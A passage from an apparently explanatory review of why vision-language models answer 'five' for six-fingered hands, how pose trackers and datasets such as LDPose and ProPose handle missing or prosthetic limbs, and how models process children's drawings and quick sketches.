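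### Five attempts to weaken the prior

*CounterCount* then changed the question, the picture or the model's processing to see which changes would make the model give the usual count less often.

| Change | Models | Accuracy on altered images | Share of usual counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General name for the subject | 16 | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Blur around the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
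| Warning about altered images | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Thinking mode | 4 | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |
| More attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 points | −4.0 points |

The first test replaced names such as "parrot" with general words such as "animal". This made almost no difference, so the picture, rather than the name in the question, seems to trigger the usual answer. The test is less informative for hands, because the word "fingers" reveals the subject even if "hand" is replaced.

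Next they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognise. The models then counted more accurately, which suggests that recognising the subject causes some of the errors. Blurring could not have removed all the errors, because a leg or a feather often shows what kind of animal it belongs to.

The warning said that some images had unrealistic counts and that the models should count only what was visible. It raised mean accuracy to 53.8%, and the paper reports exactly the same gains for the blur. Human accuracy barely changed, from 97.5% to 97.8%. If the language models had received strong evidence of the altered parts and a prior had merely outweighed it, a believable warning should have corrected far more answers. Either much of the evidence was missing, or the warning did not change the models' expectations.

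Thinking mode, which has a model write out its reasoning, produced a similar gain. The researchers tested it once on each of four models and note that results for individual models could vary between runs.

The last test measured attention, the mechanism that weights how much information a token takes from each of the other tokens. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly about an altered image, the token that produced the answer gave 35.2% more attention to the altered parts than when the model answered wrongly. For Gemma-3-4B the difference was 19.6%. This correlation doesn't show that attention caused the correct answers, since a conspicuous extra leg may both attract more attention and be easier to count.

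The researchers manually doubled or tripled the attention weights on the altered parts in 5–10% of each model's attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention. In some versions they also hid the rest of the image from those heads. Accuracy rose for all 14 open models. This change adds nothing to the image tokens, so the language models must already have received some information that they had not been using.

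However, the 3.3-point gain amounts to only about 18 of the 554 images. The researchers tried 12 settings and reported the best result for each model, so luck may account for part of the gain. They also had to mark the altered part in advance, which nobody could do for a new photograph without first noticing what was odd about it.

Each of these changes closed at most about a tenth of the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered images. These results are good evidence that the prior contributes to the gap, but much weaker evidence that it is the main cause.

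More specific help seems to have a larger effect. *DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models counted with and without cues to the intended way of counting. The cues raised accuracy by 12.1 to 22.1 points, so the models could often carry out the right procedure but did not choose it unaided. The gap between cued and uncued accuracy was often larger for more capable models and larger thinking budgets. Frontier models remained below 50% on the benchmark, so failing to choose the right procedure was only part of their problem.

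### A path from "hand" to "five"

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong et al., 2026) follows the answer "five" back through the layers of one model, Gemma-3-4B. Its language model has 34 layers, each with an attention part and a small feed-forward network. The activations in these feed-forward networks are hard to interpret because each number contributes to many unrelated concepts.

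The researchers therefore trained a replacement, called a transcoder, for each feed-forward network. A transcoder produces nearly the same output as the original network but builds it from a large collection of features, of which at most 48 can be active for each token. This limit pushes each feature towards a single meaning. To find that meaning, the researchers looked at the images and texts that activated the feature most. One feature might respond to planets, and another to objects in groups of three.

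They then calculated how much each active feature s contributed to a later feature or output t:

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

Here a(s) is how strongly feature s is active, and w(s → t) is how strongly s influences t for the given image and text. The contributions form a graph that runs from the image tokens to the answer. People then merged features with similar functions into a simpler diagram, which the researchers call a circuit.

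The researchers gave the model a picture of a six-fingered hand and the start of a sentence about the number of fingers. The circuit ran directly from the image tokens, through a visual feature for hands and features for the number five, to the answer "5". The researchers looked for a feature that represented six, or six objects, and found none. They did find features for the number two in the upper layers, perhaps because hands come in pairs.

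The score for "6" was no higher than the scores for unrelated digits such as 7 and 1. This makes it unlikely that the model registered the sixth finger and the prior merely outweighed it. Even 100-to-1 visual evidence for a sixth finger would have left "six" at 9%, well ahead of "seven". The result fits better with the encoder losing the finger, or the later layers discarding it completely.

In their appendix, Yang and colleagues lean towards the encoder as the cause. When they traced an addition problem in the same model, they found features for groups of three objects, so some information about number does reach the language model, but they found nothing comparable for the hand. In the main text, they attribute the error to both the encoder, which emphasises "hand" in general, and the later layers, which amplify that signal until it overrides any counting.

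This is the only one of these studies that traces the six-finger error itself, but it has serious limits. Gemma-3-4B is a small model that did poorly even on the typical images in AdversarialAnatomyBench. The researchers built the circuit by hand and acknowledge that this makes it hard to evaluate quantitatively. Their search could also have missed a feature for six, because the transcoders only approximate the model and the researchers pruned weak contributions from the graph.

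They also tested some of their circuits by intervening in them. For example, when they suppressed the features for Mars and activated those for Earth, the model's answer changed to match. They describe no such test for the hand. It would have been useful to know whether suppressing the hand feature stops the model from answering "five", and what it answers instead.

### Correct counts inside models that answer wrongly

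Several groups have found correct counts in the activations of models that gave wrong answers, though they worked with shapes and game pieces instead of hands. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) tested four small vision-language models from the InternVL2 and Qwen3-VL families on pictures of one to nine circles, squares and triangles. They trained separate probes to predict the true number of shapes, the model's answer, and whether that answer was wrong.

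The two InternVL2 models gave the right number for only 24–43% of the pictures. All but the simplest type of probe for the true count scored above 80% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications. These probes worked best in earlier layers than the probes for the model's answer, and the two kinds of probe relied on largely different directions in the activations. These results are consistent with the models encoding the correct count but not using it when they write the answer.

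A probe can find information that the model never uses, so El-Shangiti and colleagues also tried to change the answers. In InternVL2-1B, they pushed the activations away from the direction for the number the model had given and towards the direction for the true number. Accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% on one set of pictures and by 6 to 8 points on two others. Pushing in random directions did not help, so the number directions do influence the answer. But the researchers needed the true count to choose the direction, so the experiment does not show that the model could have found the right answer by itself.

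Their practical method avoids this problem. When the error probe predicted a mistake, they told the model that its answer was definitely wrong and asked again. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points on average. InternVL2-4B gained the most, 15.6 points, but asking it again about every picture worked just as well. The probe made a clearer difference for InternVL2-1B on the same pictures. Asking again about every picture lowered accuracy from 26.5% to 23.5%, while asking again only when the probe predicted an error raised it to 31.8%.

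Probes can also take shortcuts. El-Shangiti and colleagues trained some error probes on the vision encoder and concluded that these probes' high scores were probably spurious. Pictures with many objects look more crowded and also cause more mistakes, so a probe can predict errors from crowding alone.

Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) object more broadly to studies of this kind in *Counting Circuits*. They write that on simple synthetic pictures, a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy even before the VLM has processed the input. If all the dots are black and the same size, for instance, the amount of black in the picture is enough to determine the count. Finding the count in a model's activations on such pictures therefore doesn't show that the model has counted anything.

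They used a more direct method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, starting with pairs of pictures that had the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five. They ran the model on one picture, replaced some of its activations with those from the other, and checked whether the answer changed to the other picture's number. Before layer 15, replacing the activations of the image tokens changed the answer. From there the influence shifted to the last token of the prompt, where it peaked at layer 23. The correct number usually became the top candidate only in the last two layers, 27 and 28. The count evidently has to move from the image tokens to the answer in the middle of the network, so it could get lost at several points after the encoder.

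In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (ICML 2026), Pang, Hou and colleagues divided counting into three stages: telling the objects apart, registering how many there are, and naming the number. They trained a small VLM from scratch to count black stones among white ones on Go boards. It learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training pictures had at most 49 black stones.

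The small model was right on every board with up to 49 stones and on none with more. To check whether it could still tell the stones apart, the researchers trained a probe f on each image token z to detect a black stone, and added up the results over the L tokens of the board:

N = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z_L)

This sum was correct even for 120 stones, although the researchers had trained the probe on boards with at most 49. The model could also classify whether a board and a line of text contained the same number of items, with more than 70% accuracy for 50 to 99 stones, where guessing would give 50%. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes these quantities and fails only at naming them.

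Qwen3-VL-32B showed a similar pattern on smaller boards. Its accuracy fell once there were more than five stones and approached zero at about 15, while the probe's count was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. A model of this kind might therefore struggle to count six fingers even if it had no prior about hands.

But the probe only finds the stones one by one, and the researchers add them up. The result shows that the encoder preserves the position of each stone, which is strong evidence against a loss in the encoder for these pictures, but it does not show that the model ever computes the total. The comparison task is better evidence that it does, though only for the small model.

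This distinction may also resolve an apparent contradiction with the findings of Che and colleagues. They plotted the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B for pictures of dots and found well-separated groups for one to four dots but overlapping ones for higher numbers. A model could preserve the position of every dot and still form only a rough total above four. The failure would then occur when the model combines its information about the separate objects, before the naming stage.

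*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a smaller example of the same kind. Asked about a picture of three baseball players, the model LLaVA answered "Four" with 92% confidence, although the attention in its vision encoder had formed three distinct clusters. The clusters are consistent with a correct count in the encoder, but are not themselves a count.

### Where the results conflict

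The studies disagree most about the encoder. Pang and colleagues found that it loses almost nothing, whereas Yang and colleagues suspect that it loses the sixth finger. The different pictures they used probably explain much of this disagreement. Pang and colleagues sized each stone on a board to fit exactly into one image token of Qwen3-VL. Fingers touch and overlap, and in Gemma-3-4B two of them can share a token, so an encoder that preserves every stone could still blur neighbouring fingers into one.

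*CounterCount* provides a weak check because it also tested Gemma-3-4B. Extra attention to the altered parts raised this model's accuracy by 2.0 points at best, compared with 5.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. The smaller gain is consistent with Gemma-3-4B's image tokens containing less information about those parts. But the difference is only about 21 images, and Gemma-4-31B gained just 0.9 points even though it was much more accurate to begin with.

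Loss in the encoder can't fully explain the errors of stronger models. The best of them answered more than 60% of the altered images correctly, so the encoder often preserves the evidence. The prior is the better-supported explanation for these models, because blurring the context and warning the model each raised accuracy and reduced the share of usual counts.

There is good evidence that models miscount dots, shapes and stones, which have no usual number, because they have trouble adding up or naming the total. That trouble alone does not explain why 77% of the errors in CounterCount were the usual count, but it could combine with a bias toward the usual count. When Pang and colleagues showed their small model more stones than it could name, its answers clustered on a few numbers, including 49, the highest number in its training pictures. A model that fails to name six fingers might similarly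 answer "five", the number that most often goes with a hand.

The evidence suggests that the encoder causes Gemma-3-4B's errors, that the prior causes some of the errors of larger models, and that weak counting adds difficulty from about five objects upwards. None of these studies included the test that would best separate the explanations for hands. Researchers would train a probe on the encoder's output to distinguish matched pictures of five-fingered and six-fingered hands, then apply it to new pictures for which the model answers "five". If the probe could still identify the six-fingered hands, the encoder would not be the cause of the errors.

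## How tracking systems handle missing fingers and limbs

Most hand trackers return the same list of points for every hand, so they report five fingers on a hand that has four. Unlike a VLM that miscounts fingers, they could not have output the right number. Researchers who work on whole-body tracking have begun to solve this by changing what a tracker can output, though mostly for arms and legs.

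### From an image to a skeleton

Most trackers, like MediaPipe Hands, work in two steps. A detector finds each person or hand, then a second model predicts a position for every keypoint on a fixed list. The usual list for bodies comes from COCO, a large public collection of annotated photographs, and has 17 keypoints: the nose and the left and right eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. For each keypoint, many models produce a heatmap, a grid of scores for every location in the picture, and choose the location with the highest score. The software then joins the points in a fixed pattern, such as shoulder to elbow and elbow to wrist, to draw a skeleton.

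OpenPose, which many clinical researchers use to study movement, instead locates all the joints in the picture first, then groups them into people using maps that indicate which joints lie on the same limb. Its list of joints is also fixed.

Systems that estimate a body in three dimensions also often fit a template to the image. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Prosthesis-Aware 3D Human Pose Estimation*, explain that developers build these templates from data on people without amputations. A template helps the system estimate where a hidden joint is, but it cannot take the shape of a prosthesis.

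In video, MediaPipe Hands skips its palm detector as long as it can track the hand from frame to frame, according to Google's *Hand landmarks detection guide*. It uses 21 keypoints per hand, four for each finger and one for the wrist, so a missing finger leaves four keypoints with nothing to mark.

### A hand with four fingers

TensorFlow's *3D handpose* (2021), a post for programmers, shows an example of a hand tracker's output. The example has one score and one left-or-right label for the whole hand, followed by a list of named points, such as "wrist" and "pinky_finger_tip", with their coordinates. It has no field for whether a particular finger exists.

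The training process determines where the tracker puts the points of a missing finger. Write x for the image, y for the annotated position of the little fingertip and f(x) for the predicted one. If the loss is the squared distance between the two, the prediction with the lowest average loss is

f(x) = E[y | x]

which is the mean position of that fingertip over all the training images that look like x. Now suppose that someone without a little finger holds up an open hand. If everyone in the training set had five fingers, then whenever the little finger was out of sight, it was folded into the palm or behind another finger. The best prediction is therefore somewhere in the palm or behind the ring finger. A sharper camera or a larger network would only estimate that position more precisely.

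Leap Motion's *What happens when someone has less than the usual number of fingers?*, a support page for a hand-tracking sensor, describes this behaviour in a product. It explains that the software has an internal model of a hand with four fingers and a thumb. A missing finger would probably appear curled out of sight or hidden behind another one. The software might also mistake a real finger for the missing one, so that from some angles it mislabels the ring finger of a person without a little finger. The page is undated and may not be run by the manufacturer, so it is weak evidence about current products.

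As with the missing legs in *CounterCount*, a missing finger is easy to mistake for a hidden one. A program that counts raised fingers would still correctly report four if it read an open four-fingered hand as five fingers with one curled, but it could not distinguish that hand from a complete one with a finger folded down. Google Research's *On-Device, Real-Time Hand Tracking with MediaPipe* describes a gesture recogniser that works from the tracker's output. If such a program defines an open palm as five extended fingers, a person with four may never be able to make the gesture.

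Some trackers give each joint a confidence score or omit joints they can't locate well. This helps only a little in identifying missing fingers and limbs, because a low score or an empty entry can also mean that the joint is hidden or the model failed to find it.

### OpenPose on prosthetic legs

Zhou, Iskandar and Chiam (2023) made an early measurement of such errors in *Diffusion Models Enable Zero-Shot Pose Estimation for Lower-Limb Prosthetic Users*. They ran OpenPose on 16 YouTube videos of two people walking, a man with a prosthesis below the right knee and a woman with one that started above it. OpenPose's average position error for the man was 24 pixels on the prosthetic leg and 12 on the other. For the woman, it was over 100 pixels on the prosthetic leg and 10 on the other. The researchers estimated that one pixel corresponded to about 0.3 cm, so the error on her prosthetic leg averaged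 more than 30 cm.

The remedy was to change each frame before OpenPose processed it. A program traced the outlines in the frame, and an image generator drew a new picture from them, with a prompt that asked for an able-bodied person with two intact legs. The error on the prosthetic leg fell by 37% for the man and 76% for the woman. The method makes an atypical input resemble the training data. This is useful to a clinician who wants the angle of a knee, but it discards the information that the leg is a prosthesis. The method also took 8 to 10 seconds per frame.

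These results come from only two people, so they are a proof of concept. The reference positions for 12 of the videos came from a second tracker, which was itself off by about 8 pixels on the videos the researchers labelled by hand. One of the man's prostheses was a running blade. In the published version, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain that where a prosthesis had no matching joint, they placed the label to align with the intact leg as closely as possible. The reference position for a missing ankle is therefore a convention, and the error there partly measures disagreement with that convention.

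### Scores that ignore invented joints

Researchers could easily have overlooked these failures, because the standard score for body trackers ignores them. In 2025, Ying, Du and colleagues, in *LDPose*, traced the problem to the COCO format, which gives each joint a position and a visibility code v. The code is 2 for a visible joint, 1 for a hidden one whose position annotators could still mark, and 0 for one without a label. An elbow that does not exist gets a 0, exactly like an elbow that nobody labelled. The score for one person is

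OKS = Σ exp(−dᵢ² / 2s²κᵢ²) · δ(vᵢ > 0) / Σ δ(vᵢ > 0)

where dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and annotated positions of joint i, s is the size of the person in the picture, and κᵢ is a tolerance for that kind of joint. The term δ(vᵢ > 0) is 1 for joints with a label and 0 for all others.

If a person's left leg ends above the knee, a tracker that places the 15 existing joints perfectly and adds a left knee and ankle in mid-air still gets a perfect score of 1, because both sums exclude the two nonexistent joints.

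Ying and colleagues built a dataset, a loss function and a score for this problem. The dataset contains 28,065 images of 72,716 people, about 80% of whom have a limb deficiency, with pictures from Paralympic competitions, training sessions and daily life. Specialists who classify para-athletes guided the annotation. The format keeps the 17 standard joints and adds eight possible endpoints for a residual limb (the part that remains after an amputation), one above and one below each elbow and knee.

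Their score multiplies each joint's term in the upper sum by a weight γᵢ, which is 0 if the prediction contradicts itself and 1 otherwise. A tracker that correctly marks the end of a leg above the knee but also predicts a knee on that leg gets no credit for the endpoint. If the endpoint were added as a sixteenth label in the example above, the score would fall from 1 to 15/16, or 0.94.

They then trained seven models on the new data, with and without an extra loss that contrasts the endpoints of residual limbs with ordinary joints. For three of the models, the table gives average precision, a summary out of 100 that rises as more people score well.

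| Model | Standard score, without and with the extra loss | New score, without and with the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| RTMPose, small | 77.1 → 72.0 | 61.8 → 69.5 |
| RTMPose, large | 80.8 → 74.9 | 69.1 → 72.6 |
| ViTPose, large | 82.6 → 80.9 | 75.5 → 78.4 |

The extra loss improved the new score for all seven models and lowered the standard score for six of them. A developer who looked only at the standard score would have concluded that the loss made the trackers worse.

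The large ViTPose model scored 80.0 on the standard measure before training on any of these pictures, even though most of the people in them have a limb deficiency. The score was high partly because most of these people's joints are ordinary, and the model could already locate ordinary joints.

### Biological, prosthetic or absent

LDPose marks where a limb ends but leaves out any prosthesis attached to it. ProGait, a set of 412 video clips, instead labels the parts of a prosthetic leg as if they were a knee and an ankle. This works for devices built to resemble a leg, but the ankle label is arbitrary on a running blade, which has no ankle.

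*Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined the two in a dataset called ProPose, with 36,400 images of 63,000 people. ProPose adds a heel, a toe and a fingertip on each side to the 25 LDPose keypoints, for a total of 31. Each limb joint is also labelled as biological, prosthetic or absent. On a simple prosthetic arm, the elbow and wrist may be labelled absent and the fingertip prosthetic.

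The model therefore outputs a position, a confidence score and a type for each keypoint. If an annotator can see that a limb ends, they give the joints beyond the end the type "absent" and the code for a visible joint, because the absence is visible. These joints have no coordinates, so the training program uses them in the type loss but not in the position loss. A model can then learn to distinguish a missing wrist from a hidden one, at least where the picture shows the end of the arm.

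When Qi and colleagues used the new format to label the prostheses in LDPose, they found that only 0.19% of the elbows and 1.00% of the wrists were prosthetic. They searched the web but found only 1,807 more photographs. They kept 437 of these for testing and used an image editor to make variants of the other 1,370, extending close-ups to show more of the body and changing people's poses. Reviewers discarded more than half of the variants and kept 9,558. The share of elbows that were prosthetic rose to 5.81%, and the share of wrists to 8.63%.

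The test set contains only real photographs. For a medium-sized ViTPose model with an ordinary loss, the generated pictures raised the share of prosthetic joints that it labelled as prosthetic:

| Prosthetic joint | Real photographs only | With generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Elbow | 30.2% | 50.4% |
| Wrist | 55.6% | 70.2% |
| Fingertip | 32.4% | 40.0% |
| Knee | 50.5% | 56.6% |

The largest gains were for elbows and wrists, where the researchers had added the most. The test set has only 129 prosthetic elbows, so the gain there is about 26 joints, and the model still assigned the wrong type to half of them. For absent joints, accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, to 58.5%. The accuracy of the positions hardly changed.

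ProPose marks only one fingertip per hand and LDPose marks none, so neither solves the problem of the four-fingered hand. The same method would work for fingers if someone labeled each finger's joints as present or absent.

### Image editors that alter limbs

Before generating training pictures, Qi and colleagues compared how well six image editors could change the pose of people with a prosthesis or residual limb. They reviewed 100 results per editor by hand. A picture passed if the pose had clearly changed, the prosthesis or residual limb was intact, and there were no severe flaws.

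| Editor | Pose changed | Prosthesis or residual limb preserved | Severe flaws | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Image | 100% | 96% | 4% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 100% | 88% | 12% | 72% |
| GPT Image 2 | 36% | 100% | 8% | 36% |
| Seedream | 36% | 56% | 4% | 16% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 28% | 28% | 52% | 12% |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 20% | 20% | 72% | 8% |

Three of the six editors lost or altered the limb in 44% to 80% of the pictures. An editor can draw any arrangement of pixels, including an arm that ends at the elbow, so its output format cannot be the cause of these errors. Similarly, a VLM may answer "five" even though it could write "six". One plausible explanation is a strong bias toward ordinary limbs. But Qwen-Image-Edit and FireRed-Image-Edit also produced severe flaws in most of their pictures, so some of the errors may come from generally poor editing.

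The 100% for GPT Image 2 is less impressive than it looks, because the model did not clearly change the pose in 64 of the 100 pictures, and an editor that returns a photograph unchanged preserves everything in it. All the percentages in the table are multiples of four, which would be unlikely with 100 separate judgments, so there may have been closer to 25 independent cases.

These results also show a risk in using generated pictures to fill gaps in a training set. If an image editor restores a missing forearm and nobody checks the result, developers add another picture of an ordinary arm and worsen the imbalance they meant to correct. Qi and colleagues had to reject most of the pictures made by Gemini 3 Pro Image, even though it was one of the two best editors.

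### A loss for impossible limbs

A tracker that predicts each joint separately can mark the end of an arm below the elbow and still add a biological wrist to the same arm. Qi and colleagues designed a loss, ProLoss, to discourage this. It has three parts:

L = L_position + 0.05 · L_type + 0.01 · L_conflict

The first part of the loss is the usual position error. The second is the cross-entropy for the joint type, weighted in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of training examples of that type for that joint. A type that is 100 times rarer therefore gets 10 times the weight, instead of the 100 times that full reweighting would give it. Shimodaira proposed this kind of compromise for importance weights.

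The third part compares the score p_r for the end of a residual limb with the scores p_j for all the joints that could not exist on the same limb:

P_r = exp(p_r/τ) / [exp(p_r/τ) + Σ exp(p_j/τ)]

L_conflict = −log P_r, averaged over the residual limbs, with τ = 0.2

Suppose the only conflicting joint is a wrist, and the wrist and the end of the limb both score 0.9. P_r is then 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the wrist's score falls to 0.1, P_r rises to 0.98 and the loss drops to 0.02. Training therefore pushes the model to give a high score to only one of the two. The researchers added this loss only after the model had learned to locate joints, because using it from the start made the positions slightly less accurate.

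Qi and colleagues report a gain of 2% to 6% for rare prosthetic joints, which matches their results for the largest ViTPose model. That model identified 91.7% of the prosthetic joints with the full loss, 89.7% with an ordinary loss for joint type, and 85.7% when the ordinary loss could train only the final classifier. The largest improvement was for the ends of residual limbs, from 78.5% to 86.9%. But accuracy on joint type over all joints fell from 97.4% to 97.0%, because the model made a few more mistakes on biological joints, which are far more numerous. The counting model in the example of 100,000 hands likewise improved on rare cases while its average accuracy fell.

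The gain was bigger for weaker models. In the medium-sized ViTPose, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 75.5% for prosthetic joints and from 58.5% to 75.8% for absent ones. For this model, the loss function contributed more than the generated pictures.

### Video and three dimensions

A single photograph may not show whether an arm is missing or behind someone's back, but a video often does, because a hidden arm usually reappears. *InclusiveVidPose* applies the LDPose keypoints to video and records whether each limb has a prosthesis. According to Qi and colleagues, it contains 313 clips totaling 327,000 frames, and the sequence of frames helps distinguish hidden limbs from absent ones.

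Systems that reconstruct the body in three dimensions need a template whose parts can be removed. *AJAHR* (2025) classifies which parts of the body are missing, then produces a body surface without them. It was trained on synthetic pictures of amputees and tested on real photographs from the internet. *ResiHMR* (Ying, 2026) similarly adapts the skeleton to the limb loss and reconstructs the shape of the residual limb.

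None of these templates includes the prosthesis. Wen and colleagues recorded 5.6 million frames of six running-blade users with 16 video cameras, while a motion-capture system tracked reflective markers on their bodies and about every 5 cm along both edges of each blade. The researchers' format lists the person's natural joints and uses a separate set of points to trace the blade, without assigning it an ankle.

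When Wen and colleagues tried existing methods without further training, systems with a body template could not represent the prosthetic blade. Systems that reconstruct arbitrary shapes could represent it, but they were unreliable at locating joints when something blocked the view. The researchers therefore take the joints from a template system and the blade from a shape-reconstruction system, and align the two. Their data come from physical markers, so they are a better reference than another tracker's output, but six people in one laboratory cannot represent the variety of prostheses.

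### Complete hands that move differently

Trackers work on some unusual hands. In *Impact of Hand Impairment and Occlusions on Hand Pose Estimation Accuracy*, Manzone, Szymanowski and colleagues (2026) tested 13 people with a spinal cord injury in the neck, which weakens the hands and changes how people grasp, and 15 people without one. Participants wore a Microsoft HoloLens 2 headset and picked up blocks, cards and marbles. The researchers compared the hand positions estimated by the headset's tracker and four other systems, including MediaPipe, with reference positions from five surrounding cameras.

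The average error was about 13 mm, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Of the five systems, only WildHands did worse on more impaired hands, with an error about 4 mm larger for the most impaired than for the least impaired. Earlier headset studies had mixed results. One found that the HoloLens 2 measured finger tapping accurately in people without an impairment but not in people with Parkinson's disease, while another found that a Meta headset tracked the affected arms of stroke patients well.

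An injured hand in an unusual grip is at most a rare input. It still has all 21 joints, each with a true position and a place in the output format, and the tracker has probably learned from hands with similar angles at the individual joints. The joints of a missing finger have no true position, so even a more accurate tracker couldn't produce the right output.

The study has limits even as evidence about impaired movement. The groups were small, so the lack of a significant difference between them does not show that there was no difference. The researchers excluded two people with high levels of impairment who could not keep their hands in view, and could use only 38% of the frames. They discarded some frames because the length of a finger segment differed too much from its average, and these may well have been the hardest to track.

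The reference positions also came from a tracker with a fixed list of 21 joints, which the researchers ran on each camera's video before combining the results. If a participant had been missing a finger, the reference would probably have included it anyway, and a headset that reported the finger in the same place would have scored well. To test tracking on people with missing fingers, researchers would need annotators who can mark a joint as absent, as they can in ProPose.

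## Stick figures and line drawings

A stick figure usually has all the limbs that a body tracker marks, but it has no colour, shading, or texture such as skin or cloth, and its arms and legs have no width. It keeps the arrangement of the parts, with a head at the top, a trunk below it, and limbs branching off in the right places. People can recognise a person from this arrangement alone, but a model trained on photographs may have learned to rely on the features that the drawing leaves out.

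### Animating children's drawings

In December 2021, Meta released a website that makes drawn figures walk and dance. *A Method for Animating Children's Drawings of the Human Figure* (Smith, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. A detector puts a box around the figure, a second step separates the figure from the paper with a mask, and a pose model locates the 17 COCO joints. The program then applies recorded human movements to the resulting skeleton.

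The researchers took models trained on photographs and trained them further on different numbers of drawings. They then inspected the results for 571 new drawings and counted how many were good enough to animate.

| Drawings used in training | Usable box | Usable mask | Usable pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 27.1% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 60.9% | 6.4% | 54.1% |
| 1,000 | 83.0% | 19.4% | 83.0% |
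| 2,500 | 92.5% | 24.7% | 90.2% |
| 177,666, with unchecked labels | 92.5% | 16.1% | 94.6% |

Without any drawings in training, the models failed almost every time. The detector's success rate was 0.4%, though it may have found some of the other figures, because a box that cut off a foot counted as a failure. Its average precision, which gives credit for near misses, was also low, at 6 out of 100. Training on 2,000 drawings raised it to 81.

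The detector needed surprisingly little new data to find the figure. Smith and colleagues left its feature-extracting layers unchanged and retrained only the part that turns features into boxes. The features learned from photographs must therefore have contained much of the information needed to find a drawn person, even though the original detector could not use it.

The masks were much harder to predict. Many children draw only an outline, so the inside of the body is the same blank paper as the background, and the masks often had holes there. The model also often missed arms and legs drawn as single lines, especially when the rest of the figure had some width. In a photograph, an arm has two edges and something between them, but a line in a drawing can be one edge of an arm, the whole arm, a pattern on a shirt or a line printed on the paper.

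A simple method without learning did better, with 42.4% of its masks usable. It closed small gaps in the outline, filled in everything inside and kept the largest shape. It failed when the outline had larger gaps, when a limb did not touch the body, or when the paper had lines. With these masks and the models trained on 2,500 drawings, the program could animate 39.4% of the figures without help from the user.

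The last row of the table shows that more data helped only where the labels were good. The 177,666 drawings came from the website, where users could correct each step before going on. In a sample of 5,000, they had changed only 20% of the masks, far fewer than must have needed it. Smith and colleagues suspect that many users skipped this step because fixing a mask is tedious.

The fixed list of joints is also a problem here. Young children often draw "tadpole" figures, whose arms and legs attach directly to the head, and they often leave out the trunk, arms, hands or feet. The pose model still returns all 17 joints. Users of the website could not delete joints, so the instructions were to drag unwanted ones far away from the figure.

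### Labels for 25 parts

Two years later, Srivastava, Smith and colleagues (2025) tried to solve the mask problem by labelling what each part of a drawing represents. For *ChildlikeSHAPES*, they had annotators mark 25 kinds of parts, such as hands and eyes, in 16,075 drawings from the website. They trained a model called CharSegNet to assign these labels in three steps. It first finds the head, body, arms and legs, then uses this rough map to label smaller parts, and finally crops out the face and labels its features. The order matters because a dot can be an eye, a freckle or a button depending on where it is.

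The main measure was the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by their combined area and averaged over the kinds of parts.

| Model, after training on the drawings | Mean overlap | Correct pixels |
|---|---|---|
| CharSegNet | 54.8% | 93.7% |
| DFPnet, designed for cartoons | 46.7% | 90.9% |
| Mask2Former, for general use | 44.2% | 90.9% |
| Sapiens, designed for photographs of people | 43.6% | 90.7% |
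| CharSegNet in a single step | 40.9% | 91.0% |
| CharSegNet with its original image encoder | 37.9% | 90.2% |

The models label nearly the same share of pixels correctly, because most pixels belong to large areas that even a weak model gets right. Differences on the small parts show up only in the mean overlap, which working from coarse to fine raised by about 14 points.

Retraining the encoder improved its results by about 17 points, so features learned from photographs were evidently not good enough to tell a drawn hand from a drawn sleeve. The detector is a different model, and its original features were good enough to find a figure, but the encoder's results limit what one can conclude from that.

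Anything CharSegNet labels as a body part belongs to the figure, so the labels provide a mask even when the outline has gaps. Separate labels for arms and trunk also help when a drawn hand touches a hip. Srivastava and colleagues show examples of these improvements but do not report how many more drawings the program can now animate.

CharSegNet also produces plausible results for cave paintings, street signs and cubist art, which its training set did not contain. But in a person drawn from the side, it often labels the ear as an eye, because a round shape in the middle of the head is usually an eye in a child's drawing. Given a close-up of a face, it searches for a whole body inside it. The model has learned the conventions of children's drawings instead of those of photographs, and it fails when a picture breaks them.

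### Sketches drawn in 4 to 32 seconds

Animating a drawing requires the position of every limb, but a person looking at a sketch usually just wants to know what it shows. *SEVA* (Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues, 2023) studies this simpler task with about 90,000 sketches of 128 kinds of objects, such as lions, banjos and cars. The 5,563 people who drew them were shown a photograph and had 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds to draw the object. People used fewer strokes when they had less time, so the sparse sketches show what people chose to draw in a hurry, rather than what remains of a detailed sketch after strokes are removed at random.

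A group of 1,709 people then labelled 8,192 of the sketches, and the researchers compared their answers with those of 17 models. They used three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of answers that name the intended object.
- Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread. It is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers that give label i. If everyone answers "lion", it is 0. If half answer "lion" and half "dog", it is 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and for four equally common answers it is 1.39.
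- Semantic neighbour preference measures how close the other answers are to the right one in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Tiger" for a lion raises it and "teapot" lowers it. Answers spread evenly over all labels would score about 0.5.

People's answers changed steadily with the time that the artist had:

| Drawing time | Accuracy | Entropy | Semantic neighbour preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 3.1% | 1.96 | 0.63 |
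| 8 seconds | 8.2% | 1.81 | 0.70 |
| 16 seconds | 13.9% | 1.69 | 0.75 |
| 32 seconds | 19.9% | 1.56 | 0.79 |

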